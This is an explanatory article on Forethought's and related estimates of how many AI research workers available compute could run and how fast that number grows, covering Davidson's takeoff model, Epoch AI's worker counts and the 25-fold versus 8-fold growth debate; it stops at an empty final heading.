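# Forethought's estimates of how fast AI research labor will grow

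## What counts as AI research labor

AI research labor is the research work that AI systems do, including reading papers, writing code, designing experiments, checking arguments, and anything else a scientist could do through a computer. Economists have long linked the pace of technological progress to the amount of research effort, so a large supply of AI research labor could greatly speed up progress. Forethought, a research group founded in mid-2024 by Max Dalton, William MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar, estimates that supply by multiplying the computing power available to run AI systems by the efficiency with which those systems use it.

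Forethought is an Oxford nonprofit funded by private donations, according to its *About us* page. The earliest of the main works, Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), predates the group. In it, Davidson modeled how long AI would take to go from handling a fifth of the world's cognitive work to handling all of it. He was then at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In March 2025, the moral philosopher MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse estimated in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI research labor could grow about 25-fold a year. Since then, Davidson has worked with several co-authors, including Daniel Eth, Tom Houlden and the economist Anton Korinek, on AI that improves its own software.

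### From computing power to a headcount

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. AI developers use compute in two ways. Training compute is used to create a model by adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Inference compute, which Davidson's 2023 report calls runtime compute, is used to run the finished model, and is needed for as long as the model is in use. Copying a trained model takes almost no resources, so one training run can supply any number of copies, and the computing power available to run them limits how many can work at once.

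That gives a simple identity:

**number of AI workers = inference compute × inference efficiency ÷ compute needed per worker**

"Compute needed per worker" means the FLOP/s it takes to run one AI that does the work of one human researcher, using the algorithms of some starting year. Inference efficiency equals 1 in that year and rises as developers get the same ability from fewer operations. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord writes labor more compactly as L = CA, where C is compute and A is efficiency. The choice of units accounts for the compute needed per worker.

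The following example uses invented starting quantities, but its two growth rates are the ones MacAskill and Moorhouse use for current trends.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute (FLOP/s) | 10²⁰ | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 2.5-fold |
| Inference efficiency | 1 | 10 | 10-fold |
| Compute per worker, year-1 algorithms (FLOP/s) | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | none |
| AI workers | 100,000 | 2,500,000 | 25-fold |

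Year 2 has 25 times as many workers as year 1, but they are no better at research. The efficiency gain is easy to count twice. With year-2 algorithms a worker needs only 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and if the third row uses that smaller figure, the efficiency row has to go back to 1.

The table also assumes that all this inference compute goes to research, though in practice much of it is used to answer customers' questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the research share stays roughly constant, in which case it doesn't affect the growth rate. It still affects the headcount, because a company that raised the share from 5% to 10% would double its AI research staff without buying more chips.

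The matching concept for training is effective compute, which Davidson defines as software multiplied by physical compute. One FLOP of training with 2025 software, for example, might be worth ten with 2020 software. If a developer doubles its chips and also finds algorithms that need half as many operations, its effective compute quadruples. Measuring better ideas and more hardware on a single scale makes forecasting much easier, but it rests on a strong assumption. Davidson supposes that some amount of compute, perhaps an enormous one, would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, and that later ideas only reduce that amount. The scale therefore can't represent a discovery that enables something no amount of compute could have achieved with older ideas. It also excludes training data, which the 2023 model doesn't treat as a separate input. MacAskill and Moorhouse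 add that hardware and algorithms complement each other, so an exchange rate between them that holds for small changes may not hold when one grows by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and the other stays fixed.

### Research effort and human parity

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "AI research effort" for the research-relevant thinking that all running AI systems contribute at a given time. They measure it by the number of remote human researchers it would take to contribute as much. Because these researchers are remote, the comparison covers only people who work through a computer and excludes hands-on laboratory work.

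Human parity is the point at which AI adds as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a figure of roughly ten million researchers worldwide, so at parity AI would contribute as much as about ten million more. If AI later contributes as much as twenty million researchers would, AI research effort has doubled since parity.

This measure covers the whole workforce, so no single system has to match a person in every respect. Davidson's 2023 report makes a related distinction between performing a task and automating it. AI can automate a task only if it is good enough at the task and there is enough compute to replace everyone now doing it. An excellent model with only a hundred copies running would fall far short of parity.

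Davidson has since used "parity" in a different sense. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) defines AI-human parity as the point when an AI company would make about as much research progress with its AIs and no human researchers as with its human researchers and no AI developed after 2020. This definition covers one company rather than the world, and it compares AIs alone with humans alone, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what AI adds to the humans already at work. Davidson thinks humans and AIs would complement each other so strongly that together they might make ten times the progress of the humans alone. If he is right, a company that reaches parity by his definition is already well past it by MacAskill and Moorhouse's, because doubling its human research staff would at most double its progress. Readers therefore need to know which definition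 a forecaster is using to interpret a forecast of what happens "after parity".

Both definitions also reduce an uneven set of abilities to one number. Davidson expects AI at parity to be faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable than human researchers, but worse at learning a new skill from few examples. Ten million "researcher equivalents" of that sort would behave differently from ten million people. They might work quickly in well-documented fields but struggle with a newly invented technique.

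### Copies, speed, ability and thinking time

"More AI labor" can mean more copies of a model, faster copies, smarter copies, or copies that think longer about each task. Discussions often conflate these, which matters because all four use the same compute.

A language model produces its output in small fragments of text, and each fragment costs a number of operations that depends mostly on the size of the model. So, roughly:

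**inference compute = copies × fragments per second per copy × operations per fragment**

A data center that can run 1,000 copies of a model at the pace of a human researcher could instead run 100 copies at ten times that pace. The total amount of thinking would stay the same, but a chain of reasoning that used to take ten days would take one, which helps when each step depends on the one before. The owner could also run 100 copies of a larger, more capable model that needs ten times as many operations per fragment of text, or keep all 1,000 copies of the original and have them spend ten times as long on each problem, finishing a tenth as many. Each of these options uses the whole data center. Running 1,000 copies of the larger model at ten times human pace would take a hundred such data centers.

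Better algorithms and more chips increase the compute budget, but there is still a trade-off between the number of AI workers and their speed. A 25-fold gain could support 25 times as many workers, or five times as many at five times the speed, but not 25 times as many each working 25 times as fast. For simplicity, MacAskill and Moorhouse's baseline treats all gains as additional copies. They assume that progress in training only reduces the compute needed to run a given level of ability, and that new chips are only used to run more copies.

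Forethought regards the growth rate from the copies-only baseline as an underestimate, because developers can choose smarter models over more numerous ones and users tend to prefer models near the frontier. One of its illustrations is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on moves suggested by four strong players. Forethought also notes that in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times as productive as their peers, measured mainly by citations. Neither example shows how many extra copies would match a given gain in ability, since voting is a poor way to pool chess talent and citations reflect fame as well as merit. Still, it is hard to deny that numbers are a weak substitute for ability on hard problems, which suggests that the copies-only baseline leaves something out.

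Longer thinking can sometimes substitute for ability. Davidson cites an OpenAI result on mathematics problems: having a model generate 100 solutions and then picking the best raised its performance about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Generating 100 solutions takes about 100 times the compute of generating one, while a model 30 times larger takes only about 30 times as much per attempt, but the method avoids the compute needed to train the larger model. It works best where answers are easy to check, as they often are in mathematics and programming, and less well for choosing research directions, where checking may take months.

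Ord concludes that if A stands for efficiency, this whole family of models describes an explosion of labor, or of efficiency, rather than of intelligence. He treats such a model as something of a lower bound, since at every point AI could also put effort into becoming smarter and would presumably do some of both. His reasoning assumes AI that can already do research as well as people can, so it doesn't help predict when such AI will arrive.

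### From labor to progress

Doubling the researchers does not double the progress. To connect the two, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from growth economics, whose central form Ord credits to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones:

**growth rate of technology = constant × labor^λ × technology^−β**

Researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating, so doubling their number less than doubles the rate of progress. Economists call this stepping on toes, and the exponent λ (lambda) accounts for it. A λ of 1 would mean no such loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75, which means that a hundred times as many researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold.

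That value of λ may not suit AI. Forethought cites the economists Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent loss from adding human researchers to the lower ability of the people who join as research expands. Copies of a model do not get worse as their number grows, which would put λ closer to 1. But copies of one model may all tend to have the same ideas, which would lower λ again.

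The exponent β (beta) represents fishing out, the tendency of discoveries to get harder as a field advances. For the economy as a whole, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a β of 2.4, from research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. With this β, once technology has doubled, the same researchers produce growth at about a fifth of the original rate, and maintaining the original rate would take about nine times as many researchers.

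It follows that a fixed number of researchers, however large, yields slower and slower growth. For technology to grow at a steady rate, the rising labor term has to offset the falling technology term exactly, which happens when

**growth rate of technology = λ × growth rate of labor ÷ β**

If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, roughly the historical pace, this comes to 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. In the long run, then, the growth of the workforce matters more than its size, which is why so much of Forethought's argument depends on a growth rate.

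Historical data don't determine the two exponents separately. If Bloom and colleagues assume no stepping on toes at all (λ = 1), their estimate of β rises to 3.1, and the steady growth rate barely changes. The choice hardly matters for a slowly growing human workforce, but it matters a good deal for a sudden hundredfold jump in labor, which no country has ever tried. The immediate speed-up from such a jump would be 100-fold if λ = 1 and about 30-fold under the other assumption.

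The equation has no term for laboratories, experiments or the chips that experiments run on, so it will overstate what extra thinking can achieve wherever those are scarce. It also treats labor and technology as separate quantities, which they are not when the technology is AI software. Through the software feedback loop, better software means more AI workers, who improve the software further.

Any estimate of what AI will do for research has to cover how many AI workers the available compute could run, how fast their number would grow, and how much progress they would produce.

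## How many AI workers the available compute could run

In a 2023 report, Davidson estimated that the available compute could run about ten trillion AI workers by the time anyone trains an AI that can do all human cognitive work. Estimates based on a single company's existing chips range from about 100,000 to 200 million. The estimates differ mostly because forecasters assume different amounts of total compute and different amounts per worker.

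### The 2023 model step by step

Davidson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could readily perform almost all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Cognitive tasks include anything a person could do remotely and anything the brain does during physical work, so parts of a plumber's job count. "Readily" means organizations would find it profitable to use AI for the task and could adapt their workflows within a year. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020.

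Davidson's Full Takeoff Model repeats the same calculation at each short time step. The calculation starts with the effective compute of the world's largest training run, which is software quality multiplied by FLOP per dollar and dollars spent. This effective compute determines which tasks AI can do. His best guesses are that a run equivalent to 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms produces AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and that a run 10,000 times larger, at 10³⁶ FLOP, produces AGI.

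The next step is to check whether there is enough inference compute to replace the people who do those tasks, at lower cost. If there is, AI takes over the tasks and the people move immediately to the remaining work. If AI automates half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output as long as AI's output on its half keeps pace. AI workers may also far outnumber the people they replaced, which raises output further until the tasks people still do become the bottleneck. Davidson guesses that this second effect adds at most another factor of four, so the total gain is between twofold and eightfold. Automating only 20% of tasks would raise output by a factor of 1.25 to 2.

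Automating research speeds up improvements in software and chips, and a richer economy spends more on training. The next training run is therefore larger, and AI can do more tasks. Better software and chips also let more copies of the AI run. Davidson assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's potential once it can automate about 6% of tasks, and that the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run then triples each year until it reaches a cap.

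On these inputs, going from 20% to 100% of tasks would take about 12 years without help from AI and about 5 years with it. Davidson also ran a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations, drawing the uncertain inputs at random for each. The median fell to 2.9 years, with a tenth of the simulations below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. The median was shorter partly because Davidson redrew any inputs implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which reduced the typical gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold. In some simulations, AI research was also easier to automate than other work, which shortened the median further. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on the model's website, gives a median of 3.6 years, so these medians are only approximate.

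The inputs are loosely grounded. The figure of 10³⁶ FLOP draws on *Bio Anchors*, an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated training needs by comparison with biology. Davidson based the 10,000-fold gap partly on language models and human brains. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might take AI from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them, which implies a gap of about 90,000-fold. In humans, a 10% larger brain is associated with about five extra IQ points. Extending that relationship to a brain ten times as large, which he admits is heroic, suggests a gap of about 100-fold. He settled on 10,000-fold but considers anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible.

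These two guesses affect the result more than any others. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement from about 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ FLOP, the median time from 20% to 100% fell to 1.7 years. With the same change, his personal probability that the transition takes less than a year rises from about 25% to about 40%, according to his companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*.

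### Where ten trillion comes from

Davidson says that his best guesses for training and running AGI, "with some other assumptions", imply about ten trillion runnable copies. The following reconstruction gives the same number. It supposes that the chips that trained AGI are then free to run it, and that training took 10⁷ seconds, or about four months:

**10³⁶ FLOP ÷ 10⁷ seconds = 10²⁹ FLOP/s**

**10²⁹ FLOP/s ÷ 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per AGI = 10¹³ AGIs, or ten trillion**

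Both of Davidson's inputs are measured in terms of 2020 algorithms. Better software would reduce the physical compute needed for training, but the estimate stays at ten trillion copies only if the compute needed to run AGI falls by the same factor, which may not happen. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates that making training four times as efficient makes running a model only two to four times as efficient. At the low end of that range, a millionfold gain in training efficiency would bring only a thousandfold gain in running efficiency, and the estimate would fall to ten billion copies, still more than the world's population. This helps explain why Davidson found that inference compute is "rarely a bottleneck" to automation.

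The picture changes if AGI is much cheaper to train. With 10²⁸ FLOP and the same running cost, the calculation becomes:

**10²⁸ ÷ 10⁷ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 10⁵ AGIs, or 100,000**

That is not many more than the tens of thousands of people Davidson estimates were working on software for leading AI systems in 2023, and far too few to take over the world's cognitive work. Davidson warns that if training AGI takes less than 10²⁸ FLOP, there may not be enough copies to speed up research much.

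This second calculation keeps the compute needed to run each copy at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which makes sense if AGI takes little compute to train because it learns from less data. If it takes little because the model is smaller, it will also take less compute to run. One of Davidson's rules of thumb is that a model ten times larger takes about 100 times as much compute to train. By that rule, a training run 10⁸ times smaller would produce a model 10⁴ times smaller, and the chips could run a billion copies instead of 100,000. The shortage is therefore mainly a problem for AI that takes little compute to train but a lot to run.

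### Using spare compute, and what it can't replace

If inference compute is so plentiful, developers could use some of it to make up for a smaller training run. Davidson imagines a model trained with 10³⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the AGI requirement, on chips that could run 100 billion AGIs. A single copy would fall short of AGI, but with much more time to think about each problem, the copies together might match the output of a billion AGIs. Compensating for the weaker model would then take up 99% of the potential workforce.

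Davidson thinks this trade could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and possibly more. Including it in the model moves the forecast for AGI about five years earlier. This depends on longer thinking also helping with work whose results are hard to check.

Extra AI workers also need equipment. Davidson's model reserves a fixed share of tasks for machines and equipment, where neither people nor AI can replace them. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment would raise the world's output only about 6-fold, and the pace of hardware research about 100-fold. In software research, the scarce equipment is the compute used for experiments. A chip running an AI researcher can't simultaneously test that researcher's idea, so a company that used all its chips to run AI workers would have none left for experiments.

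### Criticism, and the inputs that have dated

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a review of Davidson's draft, calls it close to the best that this kind of analysis can do, but compares the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750. The review is most critical of the evidence for the 10,000-fold gap. That evidence needs to show how far apart the easiest and hardest tasks for AI are, but some of it concerned progress within a single field, such as the compute needed to go from a weak Go player to a strong one. Progress in one field is a poor guide to the spread across all tasks, because AI had already overtaken the best human players in some games while it could barely begin on other tasks.

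The reviewer also objected to averaging several estimates that were really lower bounds, since only the highest matters. Using the highest suggests a wider gap and a slower transition. In the published summary, Davidson concedes that comparisons of brain size ignore AI's uneven strengths, but keeps the best guess of 10,000-fold. A wider gap wouldn't necessarily delay AGI. If the compute needed for AGI stays the same, a wider gap means AI can do 20% of tasks earlier and has longer to help with the rest.

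Another objection is that effective compute treats a better algorithm as having the same advantage at every scale. The reviewer cited experiments in which transformers, the design behind today's language models, gained a larger advantage over an older design as training runs grew. Extending that trend from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP would make this one improvement worth about 150 times more than Davidson's method allows. That is a very long extrapolation, but it shows that multiplying software by hardware could badly understate progress. Davidson kept the multiplication but adopted another of the reviewer's recommendations, to include the tradeoff between training and thinking time, which the draft model had left switched off.

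Davidson and the reviewer also disagreed about sudden jumps and delays. The reviewer would not have been shocked if some new reasoning technique had taken AI the rest of the way within a few years. Davidson gave only about a 6% chance that AI would jump by more than ten years' worth of earlier progress somewhere around human ability. The reviewer also pointed out that runaway growth requires the delay between inventing an improvement and using it to shrink toward zero. Davidson replied, in effect, that AI companies can quickly deploy AI in their own research because that use faces less regulation and they have no outside customers to persuade. He still lengthened his personal estimates by about 30% to allow for delays and other work that the model omits.

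Finally, the reviewer wanted the model validated, for instance by starting it in 2012 and comparing its output with what happened over the following decade. The years since publication offer a partial test, and the software assumption now looks the least accurate. Davidson assumed that the efficiency of software for training AGI doubles every 2.5 years. He knew this was cautious, since most measurements at the time suggested one to two years, and he said a faster rate could bring AGI forward by two to five years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a doubling time of about 4.5 months, which is more than six times as fast as Davidson's.

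Davidson's investment figures are also out of date. In 2023 he put spending on AI software and hardware in the tens of billions of dollars a year. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research organization that also programmed Davidson's model. Epoch finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Davidson expected spending on the largest training run to grow at about that pace, but only after the world had recognized AI's importance.

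### Counting workers on existing chips

More recent estimates concern a single company. Davidson and Houlden start by imagining a company with 1,000 researchers and replacing each of them with 30 AIs that think 30 times as fast as a person. This follows Forethought's definition of ASARA, its term for AI that can fully automate AI research. Together, the 30,000 AIs do as much thinking as 900,000 people.

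Davidson and Houlden chose the two factors of 30 for concreteness and did not derive them from a stock of chips. They are consistent with another of their rough assumptions, however: that such an AI takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train and uses about as much compute as a human brain, which their figures put at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If training again takes 10⁷ seconds, the chips used for it could run a million such AIs at human speed. (The 10²⁸ here is physical compute with the algorithms of the time, so it isn't a revision of the 2023 figure of 10³⁶.)

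Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, starts from the chips. It puts OpenAI's inference compute at about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. From that and from the number of messages users send, Epoch estimates that OpenAI's models could generate about 19 trillion tokens a day, tokens being the fragments of text that a language model produces. The harder problem is deciding how many tokens equal a day of human work, and Epoch tries two methods:

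- People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate OpenAI could run 80 million workers.
- On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens. An eight-hour day would then take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

Combining the two, Epoch gets a median of 7 million AI workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. These workers can do only what AI could already do in 2025, so the estimate doesn't mean OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees.

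Epoch also divides the same compute by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a common estimate for the human brain, and gets about 100,000 workers. That is 70 times fewer than the count of 7 million, and the difference comes entirely from what counts as a worker. Davidson's 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would give about 12,000. The count of 7 million implies less than 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per worker, about 1/600 of Davidson's figure. Better algorithms since 2020 may explain part of that difference, but Davidson was also estimating the compute needed for AI that could do every cognitive task, which is a much higher standard.

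Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, apply Epoch's token method to researchers and conclude that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of "at least millions of top human researchers". They take OpenAI's capacity to be 10¹³ tokens a day and divide it by 5 × 10⁵, the average number of tokens that models produced in runs of up to eight hours on a test of AI research tasks, which gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a factor of ten either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, and "at least millions" reflects the bottom of it.

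| Estimate | Compute available | Compute per worker | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Enough to train AGI with 10³⁶ FLOP | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 10 trillion |
| Same method, cheaper training | Enough to train AGI with 10²⁸ FLOP | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 100,000 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | 30,000, at 30 times human speed |
| Epoch AI, 2025, from the brain | 10²⁵ FLOP a day | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | About 100,000 |
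| Epoch AI, 2025, from tokens | 19 trillion tokens a day | 240,000 to 8 million tokens a day | 7 million |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | 10 trillion tokens a day | 50,000 to 5 million tokens a day | 2 million to 200 million |

The last two rows share a method and a company, so their rough agreement is weak confirmation. Chan and colleagues also count the tokens the models wrote while attempting the tasks, but matching an expert may take more. Most importantly, they assume that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's systems. If it needs a model ten times as expensive, or ten times as much thinking, the estimate falls from 20 million researchers to 2 million.

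If a company used only 5% of this capacity for research, the central estimate would fall from 20 million to 1 million. That would still be far more than the number of people doing frontier AI research today, which 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* puts at probably under 10,000.

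## How fast AI research labor grows

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research labor will grow 25-fold a year, assuming that current trends last until AI reaches human parity. Data from 2025 and 2026 support their figure for yearly growth in inference compute (2.5-fold), but their figure for inference efficiency (10-fold) looks too high. With a lower efficiency figure, AI research labor would grow about 8-fold a year, still far faster than the number of human researchers, which grows 4% a year.

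### Where 25-fold comes from

MacAskill and Moorhouse give two reasons for the 10-fold efficiency gain, one of which is a fall in prices. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in November 2022. By early 2025, the cloud provider Nebius charged about $0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That is a 500-fold fall in what they call "less than 3 years". Their 10-fold figure is between the annual rate for a full three years, which is 8-fold, and the rate for the 27 months that had actually passed, which is more than 15-fold.

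Their other support comes from trends in AI training. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance about 3-fold a year. Together, these trends increase effective training compute 13.5-fold a year, which they round down to "over 10x". They then assume that doubling effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running AI of a given ability.

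For inference compute, they start from the total computing power of NVIDIA's AI chips, which had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. If developers keep dividing their chips between training and inference in the same proportion, inference compute grows at the same rate. As a check, they note that leading AI companies' revenue was growing 2- to 3-fold a year and that a dollar bought about 1.35 times as much computation each year. If profit margins stay constant, doubling revenue implies 2.7 times as much inference compute. (Tripling it would imply about 4 times as much.) They settle on 2.5-fold, so:

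**10 (inference efficiency) × 2.5 (inference compute) = 25**

This calculation converts every gain into more AI researchers of the same ability, holds research's share of compute constant, and assumes that twice as many AI researchers contribute twice as much.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention a higher figure of 75-fold, which includes post-training enhancements. Developers make these improvements after the main training run, for example by teaching a model to use tools or reason at greater length. Anthropic informally estimated that they increased effective training compute another 3-fold a year. That raises the yearly growth in effective training compute from 10-fold to 30-fold, and 30 × 2.5 = 75.

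The extra factor of three for post-training probably shouldn't be counted as more workers. Many post-training techniques improve answers by having the model think for longer, so the same compute runs fewer copies. The price comparison behind the 10-fold estimate also already includes post-training, because both GPT-3.5 and Llama were finished products. Multiplying that estimate by three would therefore count post-training twice.

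### Testing the efficiency gain

The assumption that training gains translate fully into cheaper running conflicts with one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's own footnotes. It cites Hoffmann and colleagues, who found that developers get the most from a training budget by increasing model size and training data in equal proportion. Under that rule, a model half the size costs half as much to run but a quarter as much to train, because it is smaller and also learns from half the data. The footnote concludes that doubling inference efficiency takes four times the effective training compute. A 10-fold gain in training would then make AI only √10, or about 3.2, times cheaper to run:

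**3.2 × 2.5 = 8**

The footnote also cites Jones, who found in experiments with a simple board game that 10 times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much computation during play. This result favors the higher figure, but it isn't clear how well it carries over to language models. Davidson and Houlden's range, in which a 4-fold training gain cuts the compute needed to run a model by a factor of 2 to 4, covers both possibilities. On their numbers, AI research labor would grow 8-fold to 25-fold a year, with the headline estimate at the top of that range.

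Updating the training trend helps only a little. Epoch AI now estimates that frontier training compute has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. With 3-fold algorithmic progress, effective training compute grows 15-fold a year, and the square-root rule gives labor growth of just under 10-fold.

Even the square-root rule may overestimate efficiency gains, because it treats extra training chips as if they were better algorithms. Using more chips to train a larger model doesn't reduce the compute needed to run a model with last year's level of ability. If only the 3-fold algorithmic gain counted, efficiency would rise 1.7-fold and labor about 4.3-fold. Developers can exceed this by training small models on much more data than would be optimal for training alone, which the venture capital firm a16z lists as a major reason for falling prices. But this practice can't supply new gains indefinitely.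 MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that each technique for trading training compute against inference compute saves about one order of magnitude in total.

### What prices show

In the Llama example, MacAskill and Moorhouse mistakenly give the model's release date as July 2023, but Epoch AI dates it to July 23, 2024. The mistake doesn't affect their 10-fold figure, since they measured the price fall up to early 2025, though it would badly distort any comparison between release dates.

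One such comparison uses model size instead of prices. According to the same footnote, GPT-3.5 had 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and the Llama model had 8 billion, so GPT-3.5 needed about 22 times as many operations to produce a token. Over the 20 months between the two releases, that is about a 6.5-fold gain per year. The mistaken date would make it 120-fold. On this comparison, algorithms account for only about 22-fold of the 500-fold fall in price, and the remaining factor of 23 has to come from cheaper or better-used hardware and changes in pricing.

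The estimated rate of price decline also depends on the starting point. In March 2023, just over three months after GPT-3.5 came out, OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored slightly higher on MMLU and cost a tenth as much. The remaining 50-fold fall in price took another two years, a rate of about 7-fold a year.

Epoch AI made a much broader comparison, tracking the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of six tests and measuring how quickly the price fell. The rates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. When Epoch dropped data from before 2024, the median rose to 200-fold. Taken at face value, even the 50-fold median would imply that labor grows 125-fold a year.

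There are reasons not to take the fall in prices at face value. The prices are per token, and Epoch left out reasoning models because they use so many more tokens. Small models may also do well on a test because their developers trained them on similar questions. And prices include profit. Epoch found no clear evidence that shrinking margins explained the fall, but it didn't model margins. a16z thinks competition between companies hosting the same open models did reduce them.

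In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) deal with most of these problems. They measured the cost of running an entire test, so a model that used more tokens counted as more expensive. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on PhD-level science questions and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics between April 2024 and October 2025. The estimate for software engineering was 4.7-fold a year, but it is based on so little data that the cost may not have fallen at all.

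Gundlach and colleagues then looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. The models' costs fell about 4.6-fold a year in science and 4.7-fold in mathematics. Dividing by the yearly improvement in hardware prices left about 3.2-fold for science and 3.3-fold for mathematics, which they attribute to better algorithms.

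An estimate of AI labor needs the same hardware correction. Cheaper chips lower the price of running a model, but they also help the supply of inference compute grow 2.5-fold a year, so multiplying the uncorrected price fall by compute growth counts the chip improvements twice. With the corrected price fall, labor again grows about 8-fold a year. This matches the square-root rule, though the two calculations share almost no data. 80,000 Hours gives a minimum close to the corrected price fall, reporting that the number of models a fixed set of chips can run has grown more than 3-fold a year over five years.

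The best argument for a higher number is that costs fall fastest for the most capable models. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group on the science test, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. AI systems that can do research would presumably belong near the top. But GPT-3.5's price history suggests that a new level of ability gets cheaper very quickly at first and more slowly later. Growth of 25-fold or more is therefore plausible for a year or so after AI first matches human researchers, but 8-fold seems a better estimate for later years.

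Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, which means prices fall less than 2-fold a year. These slower trends don't lower the 25-fold estimate because they don't hold ability fixed: models within each tier keep improving. They do suggest that customers take much of the gain as better models.

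### Rising compute per task

Running AI of a fixed ability keeps getting cheaper, but the best available performance isn't getting cheaper to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the typical cost of running their tests had stayed flat or risen, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. Some models cost thousands of dollars to run on the software engineering test. They also cite Ord's account of an OpenAI breakthrough on the reasoning test ARC-AGI, which reportedly cost $3,000 to run.

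Ord also found moderate evidence that the cost of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, rises faster than the length of the task, so that a three-hour task costs more than three times as much as a one-hour task. For some models, the cost per hour was already close to that of a human. Agents are expensive partly because they call the model repeatedly, taking 20 to 100 turns per task according to a talk summarized in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*.

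This evidence lowers the expected starting number of AI researchers more than their expected growth rate. The first AI to match a good researcher may need so much computation that a company can run only a few copies. If the computation needed for that level of ability then falls as it usually does, the number of copies will still multiply each year. Growth will be slower if developers keep using their efficiency gains for longer reasoning, as they have been doing, though each copy should then accomplish more.

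Reasoning is also becoming more efficient. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post on Epoch AI's data, compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of a set of university-level mathematics problems. o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million that December. This supports rapid growth in AI research labor, although the comparison covers only one test and the newer model may use more computation per token.

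### Growth in inference compute

The 2.5-fold figure for compute has held up better than the one for efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6-fold in 2023, following the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The total stock of computing power has grown faster, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but its growth will slow toward 2.5-fold if sales keep growing at that rate. Using the recent growth rate of the stock raises the 25-fold estimate slightly, to 33-fold, while using the growth rate of sales leaves it unchanged.

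Another of Epoch AI's measures implies faster growth. It accounts for memory and communication between chips, which affect how many models can be run, as well as FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimates that, by this measure, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Combined with a 3.2-fold efficiency gain, that would mean labor growth of about 15-fold. However, the 4.6-fold figure covers only one year, and it may partly overlap with the efficiency gain. Gundlach and colleagues' hardware correction covers only the price of computation, so their 3.2-fold estimate may already include some of the benefit of better memory.

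Growth could slow for individual companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded faster than the world's supply of AI chips by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects that within a few years they may hold so much of the total that their growth depends on overall production. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch thinks speeding up production would require dramatic economic changes.

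### Comparison with human researchers

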